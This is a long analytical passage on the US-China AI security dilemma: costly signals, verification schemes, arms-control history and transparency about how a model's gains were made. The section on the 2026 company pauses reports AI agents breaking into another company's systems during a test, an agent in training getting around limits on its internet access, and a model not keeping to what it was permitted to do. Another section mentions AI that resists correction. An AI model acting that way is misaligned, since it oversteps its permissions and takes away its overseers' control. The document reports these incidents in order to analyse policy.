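Chinese writers who suspect American motives do not seem to expect imminent defeat. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts did not see a "moment of profound strategic disadvantage" approaching. He added that they think freely available models, though less powerful, will help China gain influence over the world's AI networks in the long run. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public".

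Those last words matter, because a government running a secret crash programme would not announce it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a secret Chinese race. If official silence about a race is 80 per cent likely when there is one and 95 per cent likely when there is not, the silence lowers her estimate only to about 17 per cent. What companies do is more informative. Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their best-known models, which gives every rival a copy. If that is 30 per cent likely in a race for exclusive control and 80 per cent likely otherwise, her estimate falls to about 7 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and a company could publish one model while keeping a better one for itself.)

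Rendall and colleagues published their judgement in October 2026, but the works they cite on China's conduct date from April 2026 or earlier. Their evidence therefore covers 2025 better than the months in which American models improved most sharply. One of the cited works, from October 2025, reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if people come to believe that a race is under way.

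How much a text reveals about official belief depends partly on its intended readers. Xiao's March 2026 essay appeared in both English and Chinese on a website about Chinese-American relations, so it may be partly a message to foreigners. Chinese military journals address officers, who have less reason to reassure Americans, but an officer who wants funds for AI research has a reason to make the foreign threat look large. Some scholars also have close ties to the government. Di Dongsheng of Renmin University, whose essay *China's AI Strategy* appeared in English translation, has frequent exchanges with the foreign ministry and the state planning commission. Such ties let a scholar know what officials think, but may also make him careful about disagreeing with them in print.

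Private conversations are one way to check whether Chinese officials mean what they say publicly about AI. In July 2018 Fu Ying, a senior figure in China's legislature, said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed that AI threatened mankind and that countries should cooperate to prevent the danger. A CNAS report (2019) records similar views from Chinese diplomats and military scholars in private meetings. One official worried that AI would "lower the threshold of military action", because countries might attack more readily if machines took the risks. The agreement between public and private statements makes it less likely that the speech was only propaganda. But officials who meet a foreign researcher know that he will report what they tell him, so their remarks are weaker evidence than a leaked document would be.

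The same caution applies to American texts. A Chinese reader should not take the House committee's report for the view of the whole government. The committee is official, but it does not run foreign policy, and the government later allowed some of the chip sales the committee wanted to restrict.

The present calm may not last. Triolo thinks officials in Beijing know the American argument that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, but have probably not thought through what it implies. He suggests that if they came to believe American companies were close, they might take action they would not otherwise have considered against Taiwan, which makes the chips those companies depend on. Mazarr and Xiao were both writing months before GPT-6 Astra came out, so their work cannot show whether that model persuaded Chinese officials that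 artificial general intelligence was near.

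## Costly signals of peaceful intent

If Chinese officials came to believe that American companies were about to build artificial general intelligence, the American government might want to convince them that it would not use the system against China. A Chinese analyst would learn nothing about Washington's aims from a statement saying so, because an aggressive government would be equally likely to make it. Such a government would give up nothing by making the statement, and might keep a rival from attacking until the system was ready. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk.

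Diplomacy still has some value. Patell and Guest, who studied how the United States could reassure its rivals about AI, point out that officials who stress the same aims year after year reveal a little about their priorities. Regular meetings also help a government find out whether others believe its assurances. Mazarr suggests that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that they trust each other too little for such promises to solve the problem, but sees the promises as a baseline for further measures.

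To signal peaceful intent, a concession should be neither trivial nor ruinous. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* called for a "middling" amount of risk, and Kydd later gave the sceptics the same answer. If the western government in the river example scrapped five old tanks, its neighbour would learn nothing, and if it scrapped all its tanks, it might be conquered. It could instead scrap its bridging equipment and keep the tanks that defend its own bank. An aggressor would be reluctant to do that because it would need the equipment to invade.

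A government wrongly suspected of a crash programme cannot show peaceful intent by slowing down, because there is no programme to slow. In 1909 Tirpitz could not offer to stop finishing battleships early, because his yards were not finishing them early. A state whose new AI model came from stolen weights would have the same problem, and it could hardly clear itself by confessing to the theft. To reassure its rival, it would have to give up something else that the rival fears.

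### When a concession is safe to make

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that a state often has to make itself more vulnerable to show that it is peaceful. Montgomery thought a defensive advantage did not help, even in the world that Jervis called doubly stable, where defence has the advantage and everyone can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Scholars usually expected reassurance to be easiest there. Montgomery reasoned that when attacking is rarely worthwhile, aggressive states buy defensive arms too, so buying them reveals little about a state's aims. A peaceful state would then need to make a very large concession to stand out.

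He concluded that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive arms are distinguishable and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. A state that seeks only security can then protect itself with defensive arms, while an aggressive state still has good reason to want offensive ones.

General-purpose AI does not meet the first of these conditions, because the same model can be used for both attack and defence. A government could promise to use its models only for defence, but that promise would be cheap talk.

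### Gorbachev's half a million soldiers

One of Montgomery's cases was Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's arms policy. On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years. It would do so unilaterally, without waiting for the East-West talks in Vienna, according to the text in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988).

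The kind of forces Gorbachev gave up mattered more than the number. He promised to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, with 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* put this at a tenth of the Soviet troops there but more than 40 per cent of the tank divisions. He also included assault-crossing units, which looked particularly offensive to NATO, so the cuts were like scrapping the bridges in the river example.

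Sceptics could still explain much of the offer without assuming goodwill. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* noted that the Soviet Union was struggling to maintain a force of about 5.1 million with a shrinking pool of recruits, so even an aggressive government might have made the same cut. The foundation also asked whether the cut would fall on combat troops or construction brigades. But a shortage of recruits does not explain why Gorbachev chose the assault-crossing units, so that part of the offer was harder to dismiss.

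The Soviet cuts were also only an offer at that point. The Los Angeles Times (1988) observed that the speech would affect Western budget debates almost at once, while the cuts would presumably come later. An aggressive leader could have benefited from the speech and then found reasons to delay the cuts.

Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the speech surprised American officials and that the incoming Bush administration was reluctant to reciprocate even partly. That fits Yarhi-Milo's finding that already suspicious leaders tend to explain away costly gestures. Gorbachev had been suspicious too. According to Snyder (1988), he and his aides saw America as innately hostile but believed that Soviet self-restraint could defuse the hostility. A government can therefore make a large concession to a rival it distrusts if it thinks its own behaviour partly shapes the rival's.

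### Playing the security dilemma for money

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory in a laboratory experiment at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all undergraduates. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. A computer paired the players at random. It told each player whether he or she was benign or hostile and what the chance was that the other player was benign, which was a third, a half or two-thirds.

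Each pair then played Kydd's two-round game, with the outcomes ranked as in the earlier example. In the second round, the best outcome paid $1 and cooperating alone paid nothing. The first round paid the same amounts multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2. Between the rounds, players guessed each other's type for a 50-cent prize and said how sure they were.

Riskier cooperation was stronger evidence that a player was benign. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice as much. If the three levels of trust were equally common, so that half of all players were benign, the likelihood ratio in favour of a benign player rose from under 1.5 to more than 5. But benign players were less willing to cooperate at the higher stakes.

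Pairs of benign players therefore did best at middling stakes, but even then only a little over 40 per cent cooperated in the second round. When players knew that the other was probably benign, cooperation peaked at 54 per cent. When they knew that the other was probably hostile, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time at middling stakes.

Many of these players lost money by being suspicious. With high trust and a first round worth 0.6 times as much as the second, a benign player could expect to earn 91 cents by cooperating first and 65 cents by competing first. Across all the conditions where cooperating would have earned them more, benign players still competed 43 per cent of the time. After seeing the other player cooperate, those who had competed guessed that player's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who had cooperated.

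Yoder and Haynes allow that real policymakers may reason better than students, in which case signals would work better than they did in the laboratory. But they deliberately made the test easy. In 17 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, the theory predicted that benign players would open by cooperating. A foreign ministry has to interpret a much vaguer gesture from a government whose payoffs it has not been told.

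### Four kinds of cost

A government can make its signals more believable by accepting costs. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies these costs by when the government pays them and whether they depend on what it does later. Fearon had already described two of the four types. A government sinks costs when it spends something it can never recover, and ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise. Quek added installment costs, which the government will keep paying whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a base abroad, and reducible costs, which it pays now but can recover by keeping its word. His example of a reducible cost was a government that threatens war and builds bomb shelters, which are expensive but reduce its losses if it carries out the threat.

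Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read about a country, X, that threatened war over territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. He varied the kind of cost and its size (0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale).

| Kind of cost | When X pays | Depends on what X does later? | Free threat | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
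| Sunk | Now | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, a low-cost signal was no more convincing than a free one. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable with each increase. The four free threats scored from 3.11 to 4.45 even though none of them cost X anything, so the wording alone affected people about as much as the costs did. Quek studied threats, and a promise to leave someone alone may work differently.

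### Why burning money cannot prove restraint

Patell and Guest apply Quek's four kinds of cost to the hardest case, in which one country is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". Their appendices use a game to model how this reassurance can fail.

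A leading state is about to gain the advantage over a rival, which can attack first. The rival does not know whether the leader is aggressive or restrained. If the rival attacks, each side loses 20. If it waits and the leader then uses its advantage against it, the rival loses 100, while an aggressive leader gains 50 and a restrained leader gains nothing. If the rival waits and the leader never uses its advantage, both sides end up at 0.

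Suppose the leader can prove its good faith by destroying something valuable, and the rival will hold back if it does.

| Amount destroyed | Restrained leader if it pays | Aggressive leader if it pays | Either leader if it refuses and the rival attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10, so it pays | 40, so it pays | −20 |
| 30 | −30, so it refuses | 20, so it pays | −20 |
| 80 | −80, so it refuses | −30, so it refuses | −20 |

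A restrained leader will give up as much as 20 to avoid an attack. An aggressive one will give up as much as 70, because it also expects to gain 50 later. An aggressive leader would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, so the sacrifice doesn't show that the leader is restrained. Giving up 30 would even suggest aggression, because a restrained leader wouldn't do it. Installment costs fail in the same way, because the leader bears them whether or not it harms anyone.

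In Kydd's game, the aggressive state lost more by cooperating because it gave up a chance to exploit its partner. A leader that burns money gives up no such chance. Kydd's kind of first step could still work in principle, but it has to be in proportion to the later stakes. In the earlier example with 20 per cent trust, it had to be worth at least 40 per cent of them. When the later stakes include control over every other country, it is hard to think of a concession that large.

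A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If an aggressive leader would gain 50 by trampling its rival but lose 60 in penalties, it does better to leave the rival alone. Both kinds of leader make the promise, so the rival still can't tell them apart, but it no longer needs to. The penalty has to be at least as large as the prize, because with a penalty of 30 an aggressive leader would break its word and still gain 20.

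### Costs that shrink and governments that change

Patell and Guest give reasons why a penalty that looks large today might not be enough. One is the power shift problem, in which the leader would face the penalty only after AI had made it far stronger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments could have lost the means to retaliate. Money might also matter less. If the United States had put a tenth of its annual output at risk and AI then made its economy five times larger, the same sum would be only a fiftieth of its output.

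The type shift problem is that a restrained government may not remain one. Elections bring in new people, and power may tempt those already in office. In the example, the rival loses 20 if it attacks and 100 if it is trampled. Even a rival that is certain of the leader's present good intentions should therefore attack if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that they will change before the leader has its advantage. Patell and Guest also apply this result to tied hands, where it seems too pessimistic. If the penalty already exceeds what an aggressive government could gain, a change of government makes no difference unless the new one values domination even more.

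Reducible costs could impose a material penalty that does not depend on angry voters. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Because the arrangement could last indefinitely, the United States could not wait for the chips to be returned and then attack. But it might take them back by force, and nobody knows how many chips would be enough.

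A stronger measure, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make trampling impossible. The United States could build AI systems that lack the most dangerous abilities or that refuse to use them against another country even when an operator asks. Developers do not yet know how to make refusals reliable. Such a system could also help invent a technology that looked ordinary but turned out to be a weapon, or help build a successor without the guarantee. Patell and Guest consider guaranteeing the whole line of successors, but warn that this would probably mean building AI that resists correction, which is dangerous for other reasons. A rival would also have to verify that no system without the guarantee existed.

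Patell and Guest consider weapons that could fire only in reply to an attack, and devices that would disable American data centres if the United States struck first. They see a partial precedent for the second idea in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But both countries would have a reason to fool the sensors these systems rely on, and Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today.

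Patell and Guest think some more modest measures are possible sooner. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents governing their models' behaviour. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, including a covert one. The Pentagon could stop exempting secret programmes for AI-derived weapons from its normal reports to Congress. Publishing rules for such weapons, however, might lead a rival to think the weapons were about to arrive. Each measure would add only a little friction, but Patell and Guest hope that several together would be enough.

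### Why a doubtful rival is easier to reassure

All these difficulties depend on a rival expecting the advantage to be real. Patell and Guest think real rivals would be much less certain. Rivals may doubt that AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample them. They may also expect to catch up, in which case the reassurance needs to last only until then.

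In the numerical example, a rival attacks if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the leader will trample it. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that an advantage allowing this is possible and, if so, an even chance that the leader will get it. Even if the leader is certainly aggressive, the chance of trampling is then only 25 per cent, so the rival will wait unless it puts the chance that the leader is aggressive above 80 per cent. A few modest measures that lowered this estimate from 85 to 75 per cent would prevent a war. A rival that was certain the leader would get the advantage would attack at either figure.

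Technical doubt is unreliable protection because each surprising AI result can reduce it. If the rival's two even chances rose to 80 per cent each, the limit on its suspicion would fall from 80 per cent to about 31. The leader would then need much stronger reassuring measures just when its politicians felt least need for them. A government that wants its restraint to reassure a rival should therefore begin before the jump, when smaller steps are enough and it still has something to lose by taking them.

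### The company pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, American companies held back some of their own work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test. In September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused most other work on its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

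In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had meanwhile called on the whole industry to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. President Trump did not join their call for caution, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

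The pauses were costly, but they are poor evidence about what Washington wants. Lost training time is a sunk cost, the kind that an aggressive leader in Patell and Guest's game is most willing to incur. More importantly, OpenAI stopped because its agents were escaping its control, and a government planning to dominate China would also want agents that obey. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Washington is aggressive, and that a company would pause after such accidents with probability 0.5 under an aggressive government and 0.6 under a peaceful one. Seeing a pause would lower her estimate only to 36 per cent.

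Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra gave her even less information, because OpenAI withheld the model from the public but may still have used it internally. A foreign official could reasonably worry more about a powerful model inside an American company than about one he can buy and test. The delay was also short, as Hong was trying out GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's office work by November.

Amodei's essay came closer to tying hands, since Anthropic would embarrass itself by turning the evaluators away. But the promise concerned the safety of Anthropic's models and did not cover what the American government might do with them. Amodei has also argued for strict controls on selling advanced chips to China. A Chinese reader could take his call for a slower pace as an attempt to preserve American companies' lead, although someone who sincerely feared the technology might favour both a slower pace and chip controls.

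President Trump's refusal to slow AI development is also weak evidence of hostile intent. He would decide how the United States used a decisive advantage, so his views matter more to Beijing than those of any company. But a president who feared falling behind China would reject a slowdown as firmly as one who hoped to dominate it, and Trump was speaking partly to American voters and investors.

The pauses give Beijing evidence about who sets the pace of American AI development. After AlphaGo, Chinese military researchers treated private companies' abilities as an extension of the American state's. But a government running a crash programme would be unlikely to let its leading developer stop work and announce it, or to let another developer's chief executive campaign for a slower race. If such behaviour is 10 per cent likely under a crash programme and 40 per cent likely without one, a Chinese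 analyst who had put the chance of a crash programme at 50 per cent should lower it to 20 per cent. She would still have little reason to trust Washington more, because the evidence suggests that the restraint was not Washington's, and Washington could press the companies to end the pauses.

Restraint signals American intent only if it comes from people who can commit the United States. The government's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China is probably better evidence of its aims than anything OpenAI did, because a government seeking sole possession of superintelligence would be less likely to let its rival buy the means to build it. The sale also has a commercial explanation, so it is not strong evidence. If Congress and the president had enacted a law requiring developers to halt training after a loss of control, Beijing would have seen Washington accept a limit on its own speed,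 though an aggressive government might also want that limit for safety. A public rule against using AI-derived weapons first would bear more directly on what China fears.

Beijing learned about the pauses from company statements and newspaper reports. Chinese officials had no way to see whether a computer in an American data centre had stopped training, whereas they could count tank divisions leaving a foreign country.

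## Transparency about where a gain came from

An analyst who cannot see how a rival made a sudden gain has to guess the cause. The rival could disclose how its developers made the gain and let her check. Unlike a costly signal, which has to reveal what a government wants, this disclosure only has to show where a model came from. She would still not know what the rival plans to do with the model, but she might no longer mistake a new training method for a crash programme.

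Researchers and governments have suggested at least six measures that could help. The table shows which causes of a sudden gain each measure applies to and how ready it is as of November 2026.

| Measure | Causes it could confirm or rule out | What it leaves open | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a major release | A model the company had long held back, if the notice says when training ended | How the company made the model | Possible now |
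| Shared evaluation results | A changed test set-up, or a test that suddenly became solvable; shared odd mistakes may point to distillation or theft | Better models kept private | Possible now for public models |
| Declarations of compute | A much larger training run | Chips that nobody declared | Possible now, but unchecked |
| Hardware or on-site verification | A larger run or a better training method; could expose a stolen model | Small-scale work | Mostly unbuilt |
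| Incident hotline | None by itself, though it could carry an explanation quickly | Whether the explanation is true | Agreed, details unsettled |
| Expert exchanges | None for a particular gain, but they show how often new methods produce one | What caused this gain | Under way unofficially |

A measure that only rules out one cause of a gain can make a rival look guiltier, even if the rival cooperates and tells the truth. In the earlier calculation, the analyst put the chance of theft at 48 per cent, a crash programme at 36 and ordinary progress at 16. If an inspection proved that nobody had stolen the model, she would divide the 48 per cent between the other two explanations in proportion, and the chance of a crash programme would rise to about 70 per cent. The rival also needs to show her what did cause the gain.

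Expert exchanges could do a lot, although they look like the weakest measure in the table. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists unofficial meetings between Western and Chinese scientists among the early steps towards cooperation. Scientists at such meetings need not reveal how they trained their models. If they persuade an official that ordinary research produces sudden gains more often than she had thought, she will find a crash programme a less likely explanation for one, even if she never considers that the model might have been stolen.

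Notices and declarations would add little work for governments because companies may already have to report much of the information at home. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sorted the requirements that governments were then beginning to place on AI companies into four groups: giving notice of very large training runs, describing their security, reporting large data centres and big foreign cloud-computing jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. A government that holds such reports could pass a summary to its rival. But these rules apply above a compute threshold, so they are least likely to cover a gain that came from a better method, distillation or a copied file.

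### Checking a developer's account

A company's claim that it found a better training method is weak evidence until someone can check it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how one government could check another's AI development without learning its secrets. Inspectors would have to establish that the developer built its models the way it claims, that the models have the properties it claims, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody is hiding a large data centre.

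When a gain is unexplained, the developer's account of how it produced the model matters most. In one possible check, the developer would keep records of its data, code and training. Inspectors would repeat part of the training on a small cluster of computers that both governments trust, and see whether the results match the records. Power meters would show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. A company that had found a better method could pass this check, but a thief who had only the finished model would have to forge training records that matched the inspectors' results.

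Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle work independently. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Governments could begin these three with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. The technical checks could eventually be more precise, but the researchers expect cheats to be able to get round them until engineers make substantial progress.

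A government with something to conceal would also choose the method inspectors were least likely to detect. If they would catch a forged training record 90 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent, it would build the data centre. Baker and colleagues limited their study to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Copying a model takes almost no computing power, and a thief could run a few copies without reaching that scale. Someone who used the stolen model for a large research programme would be easier to catch.

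In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. They note that governments may refuse an agreement whose terms they cannot check. A summary from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where the project was based, describes the ideal as a scheme that proves one government is following the rules while protecting both governments' most important secrets. By April 2026, Harack thought new tools could achieve this for states and companies (*AI Verification*, 2026).

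Reaching political agreement on verification may take longer than building the tools for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that key decision-makers are already committed to cooperating, but a government that has just decided its rival is running a crash programme probably isn't.

### A treaty stage for misread gains

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would ban the largest training runs (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also sketches six stages by which the United States and China might reach such an agreement. Stage Two is meant to reduce the risk that either side will misread rapid AI developments as "signs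 of imminent aggression".

In that stage, secure channels would connect senior AI and cybersecurity officials in the two countries. Each year the governments would confidentially describe their most consequential AI systems, including each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres. They would also give notice of training runs and releases above an agreed size. Scher and colleagues call the stages a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

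Notice of a large training run would prepare the other side for a gain that came from more compute. But the annual disclosures leave out algorithms, so a government whose engineers had found a better method would have no agreed way to show that this caused the gain. A yearly report would also come too late for a jump that alarmed officials in the spring and might lead to a crisis by summer.

Under a faster procedure in the full treaty, a government with a concern notifies the other, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues adapted this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and thought even five might be too long. The procedure doesn't require a ban on superintelligence, so two governments could adopt it much earlier to ask how the other achieved a gain and get a prompt answer.

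The same treaty would authorise its members to sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort if they had credible evidence of a forbidden project. A Chinese official asked to list data centres and their capacities would notice that an air force could also use the list to choose targets.

### Inspections that help an attacker

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argued that this problem explains much of the history of arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure the inspecting state that its rival is complying, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces. Where no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the states will not reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one.

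A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a state would gain 4 by cheating on an agreement undetected and lose 6 if inspectors caught it. It will comply only if inspectors would catch it at least 40 per cent of the time. The inspecting state values the agreement at 5 and an attack without inspections at 3, but inspections make an attack more valuable by revealing where to aim. If perfect inspections would add 4 to the value of an attack, and weaker ones proportionately less, the inspecting state prefers peace as long as inspections catch no more than 50 per cent of cheating. Any regime that catches between 40 and 50 per cent will work. If perfect inspections would add 10, the limit falls to 20 per cent, and no regime works because compliance still requires at least 40.

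Iraq was in this position after the Gulf War of 1991. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies had few direct signs of active programmes, but they knew how well Iraq had hidden earlier ones and presumed it was still hiding them. Coe and Vaynman count the failure of inspections among the causes of the 2003 war.

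Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of exposing its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to verify that Germany stayed weak. The great powers still limited their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections. The superpowers later accepted inspections in the rare cases where they judged the risk to be mild, as in the second round of talks on intermediate-range missiles.

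Coe and Vaynman contrasted warships with cyber weapons, which are harder to limit because they are not large physical objects that anyone can tell apart from civilian ones. General-purpose AI is hard to limit for the same reason, so inspectors would have to look closely. But a data centre also contains the model weights, so an inspector checking whether a company had stolen a model might be able to steal one. Baker and colleagues describe technical checks meant to ease this trade-off, in which a device that both sides trust confirms the result without showing inspectors the model.

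The trade-off also differs between countries. Coe and Vaynman expected inspections to do less harm in a country where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them. That describes the United States better than China, so identical rules for both might seem reasonable in Washington and dangerous in Beijing. But American companies may have more valuable models to lose. Vaynman has since argued in a book that political uncertainty inside a country, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

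### When the truth is alarming

Even safe and accurate disclosure could provoke an attack if it proves that a rival is about to become much stronger. In the fishery example, the western government does better to attack once it thinks a jump in eastern power is more than 62.5 per cent likely. If it puts the chance at 40 per cent and learns nothing more, it stays at peace. If the east gives reliable notice of every coming jump, the west will attack in the 40 per cent of cases where one is coming.

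If the west initially puts the chance of a jump at 70 per cent, it attacks unless it learns more. Reliable notice would prevent a war in the 30 per cent of cases where no jump is coming. Transparency therefore helps most when rivals are more frightened than the facts justify, and can do harm when they have underestimated a real danger. The east could also respond to the notice requirement by giving up the jump, because it could no longer jump in secret.

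A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining power, so the most useful disclosures are about what will happen next. A frightened government needs to judge whether to expect another gain of the same size. Evidence that the developer plans no larger training run, or that its gain came from a one-off source, helps with that judgment more than proof that the current model is excellent.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) finds a related problem in a model of the race to artificial general intelligence. Verification slows the race while the competitors are still doing research, but it adds instability at the end, when one of them can break out and win. Tan thinks an agreement to share the winner's gains could reduce the danger.

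Verification also works only while the other side has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement under which the leading country and a follower six months behind both pause work on more capable AI. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats could catch up. At first, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level at which the leader paused, but after two years it would need less than six. As that time shrinks, each country has to monitor the other more closely, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the paper's main example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

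These results come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring and leaves out Coe and Vaynman's security cost, so a real agreement might be harder to sustain. Theft would be even worse for the leader, because a follower that copied the leader's weights would not need 12 months, or even one.

### Why a thief cannot reassure its victim

Suppose a Chinese intelligence service has stolen an American company's model, the company has not noticed, and American officials think a crash programme produced China's gains. The Chinese government could correct them by admitting the theft, but that would invite sanctions and prompt the company to fix its security. It would also reveal that China's own researchers were a year behind, the kind of weakness Britain did not want inspectors to see.

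Suppose an American attack would do the Chinese government 100 units of harm and confessing to the theft would do it 10. Confessing is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 10 percentage points. Chinese leaders are unlikely to believe the danger is that great, especially if they know they have no crash programme and assume Americans can see this. The diplomats who could explain the gain may not know about the theft.

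The government will therefore probably say nothing or give a false account. It could claim that its engineers found a better training method, but a government hiding a crash programme would claim the same, so the claim would be weak evidence. It could also increase suspicion if American scientists asked for details and got none. Suppose that 60 per cent of developers with a real new method could show convincing details, compared with 10 per cent of those in a secret crash programme. An official who overlooked theft and considered only these two explanations might start with a 70 per cent chance of a crash programme. When the details failed to appear, the official would raise that to 84 per cent.

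Better verification would make things harder for the thief. If honest developers could easily prove how they had trained their models, and all of them did, a refusal would rule out ordinary progress. The analyst who had considered theft would then put its probability at 57 per cent and that of a crash programme at 43. An official who had never considered theft would be certain of a crash programme, the only explanation left. Iraq had no active weapons programmes to hide, but it had another reason to keep inspectors out, and American officials drew the wrong conclusion from its refusals.

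A private channel could make a confession less damaging. The thief's government would avoid public humiliation, and the American government could choose not to retaliate. Unusually for a claim about AI, the confession would also be easy to check, because the company could compare the thief's copy of the weights with the original. But the American government could not commit in advance to leniency, and repeated leniency would encourage more theft. Even proof of theft would not rule out a crash programme alongside it.

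The thief might instead confess to something less serious. It could say that its developers had distilled the American model, which American companies already accuse Chinese companies of doing. This would be false, but it would lead American officials to forecast, roughly correctly, that China's next gains will depend more on American models than on a secret national effort. A close comparison of the two models might expose the lie, since distillation would not reproduce the original's weights.

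A company can look for evidence that its model was stolen without the thief's cooperation. It can search its records for signs that someone copied a very large file, and test whether a foreign model gives the same peculiar answers as its own. It can also train its model in advance to give an odd reply to a question that nobody else would ask. If the thief never lets outsiders use the stolen model, only the records will help. Security at the companies was poor enough in 2024 to make undetected theft plausible. Belfield noted that none of them met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, which is meant to stop criminal gangs. The higher levels are designed to stop hostile states.

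Suppose a search would find evidence 60 per cent of the time if a theft had happened, and never otherwise. The analyst who put the probability of theft at 48 per cent has a 29 per cent chance of finding evidence. If the search finds nothing, she should lower her estimate for theft to 27 per cent and raise her estimate for a crash programme from 36 to 51 per cent. Looking for a theft can therefore increase suspicion too, although she would still be less suspicious than an official who had never considered theft.

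A government that detects the theft may hesitate to announce it, because the thief would learn which records exposed it. Coe and Vaynman call a similar problem the disclosure dilemma, in which a state that publishes evidence of a rival's cheating may lose its ability to detect more of it. But correcting the mistaken reading does not require an announcement. The company has to tell its government, and investigators have to tell the analysts who track foreign AI. Both steps can happen in secret and without the thief's help, which makes this the most promising way to correct the mistake.

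### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to build a channel that could carry some of these explanations. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a bilateral channel for incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day.

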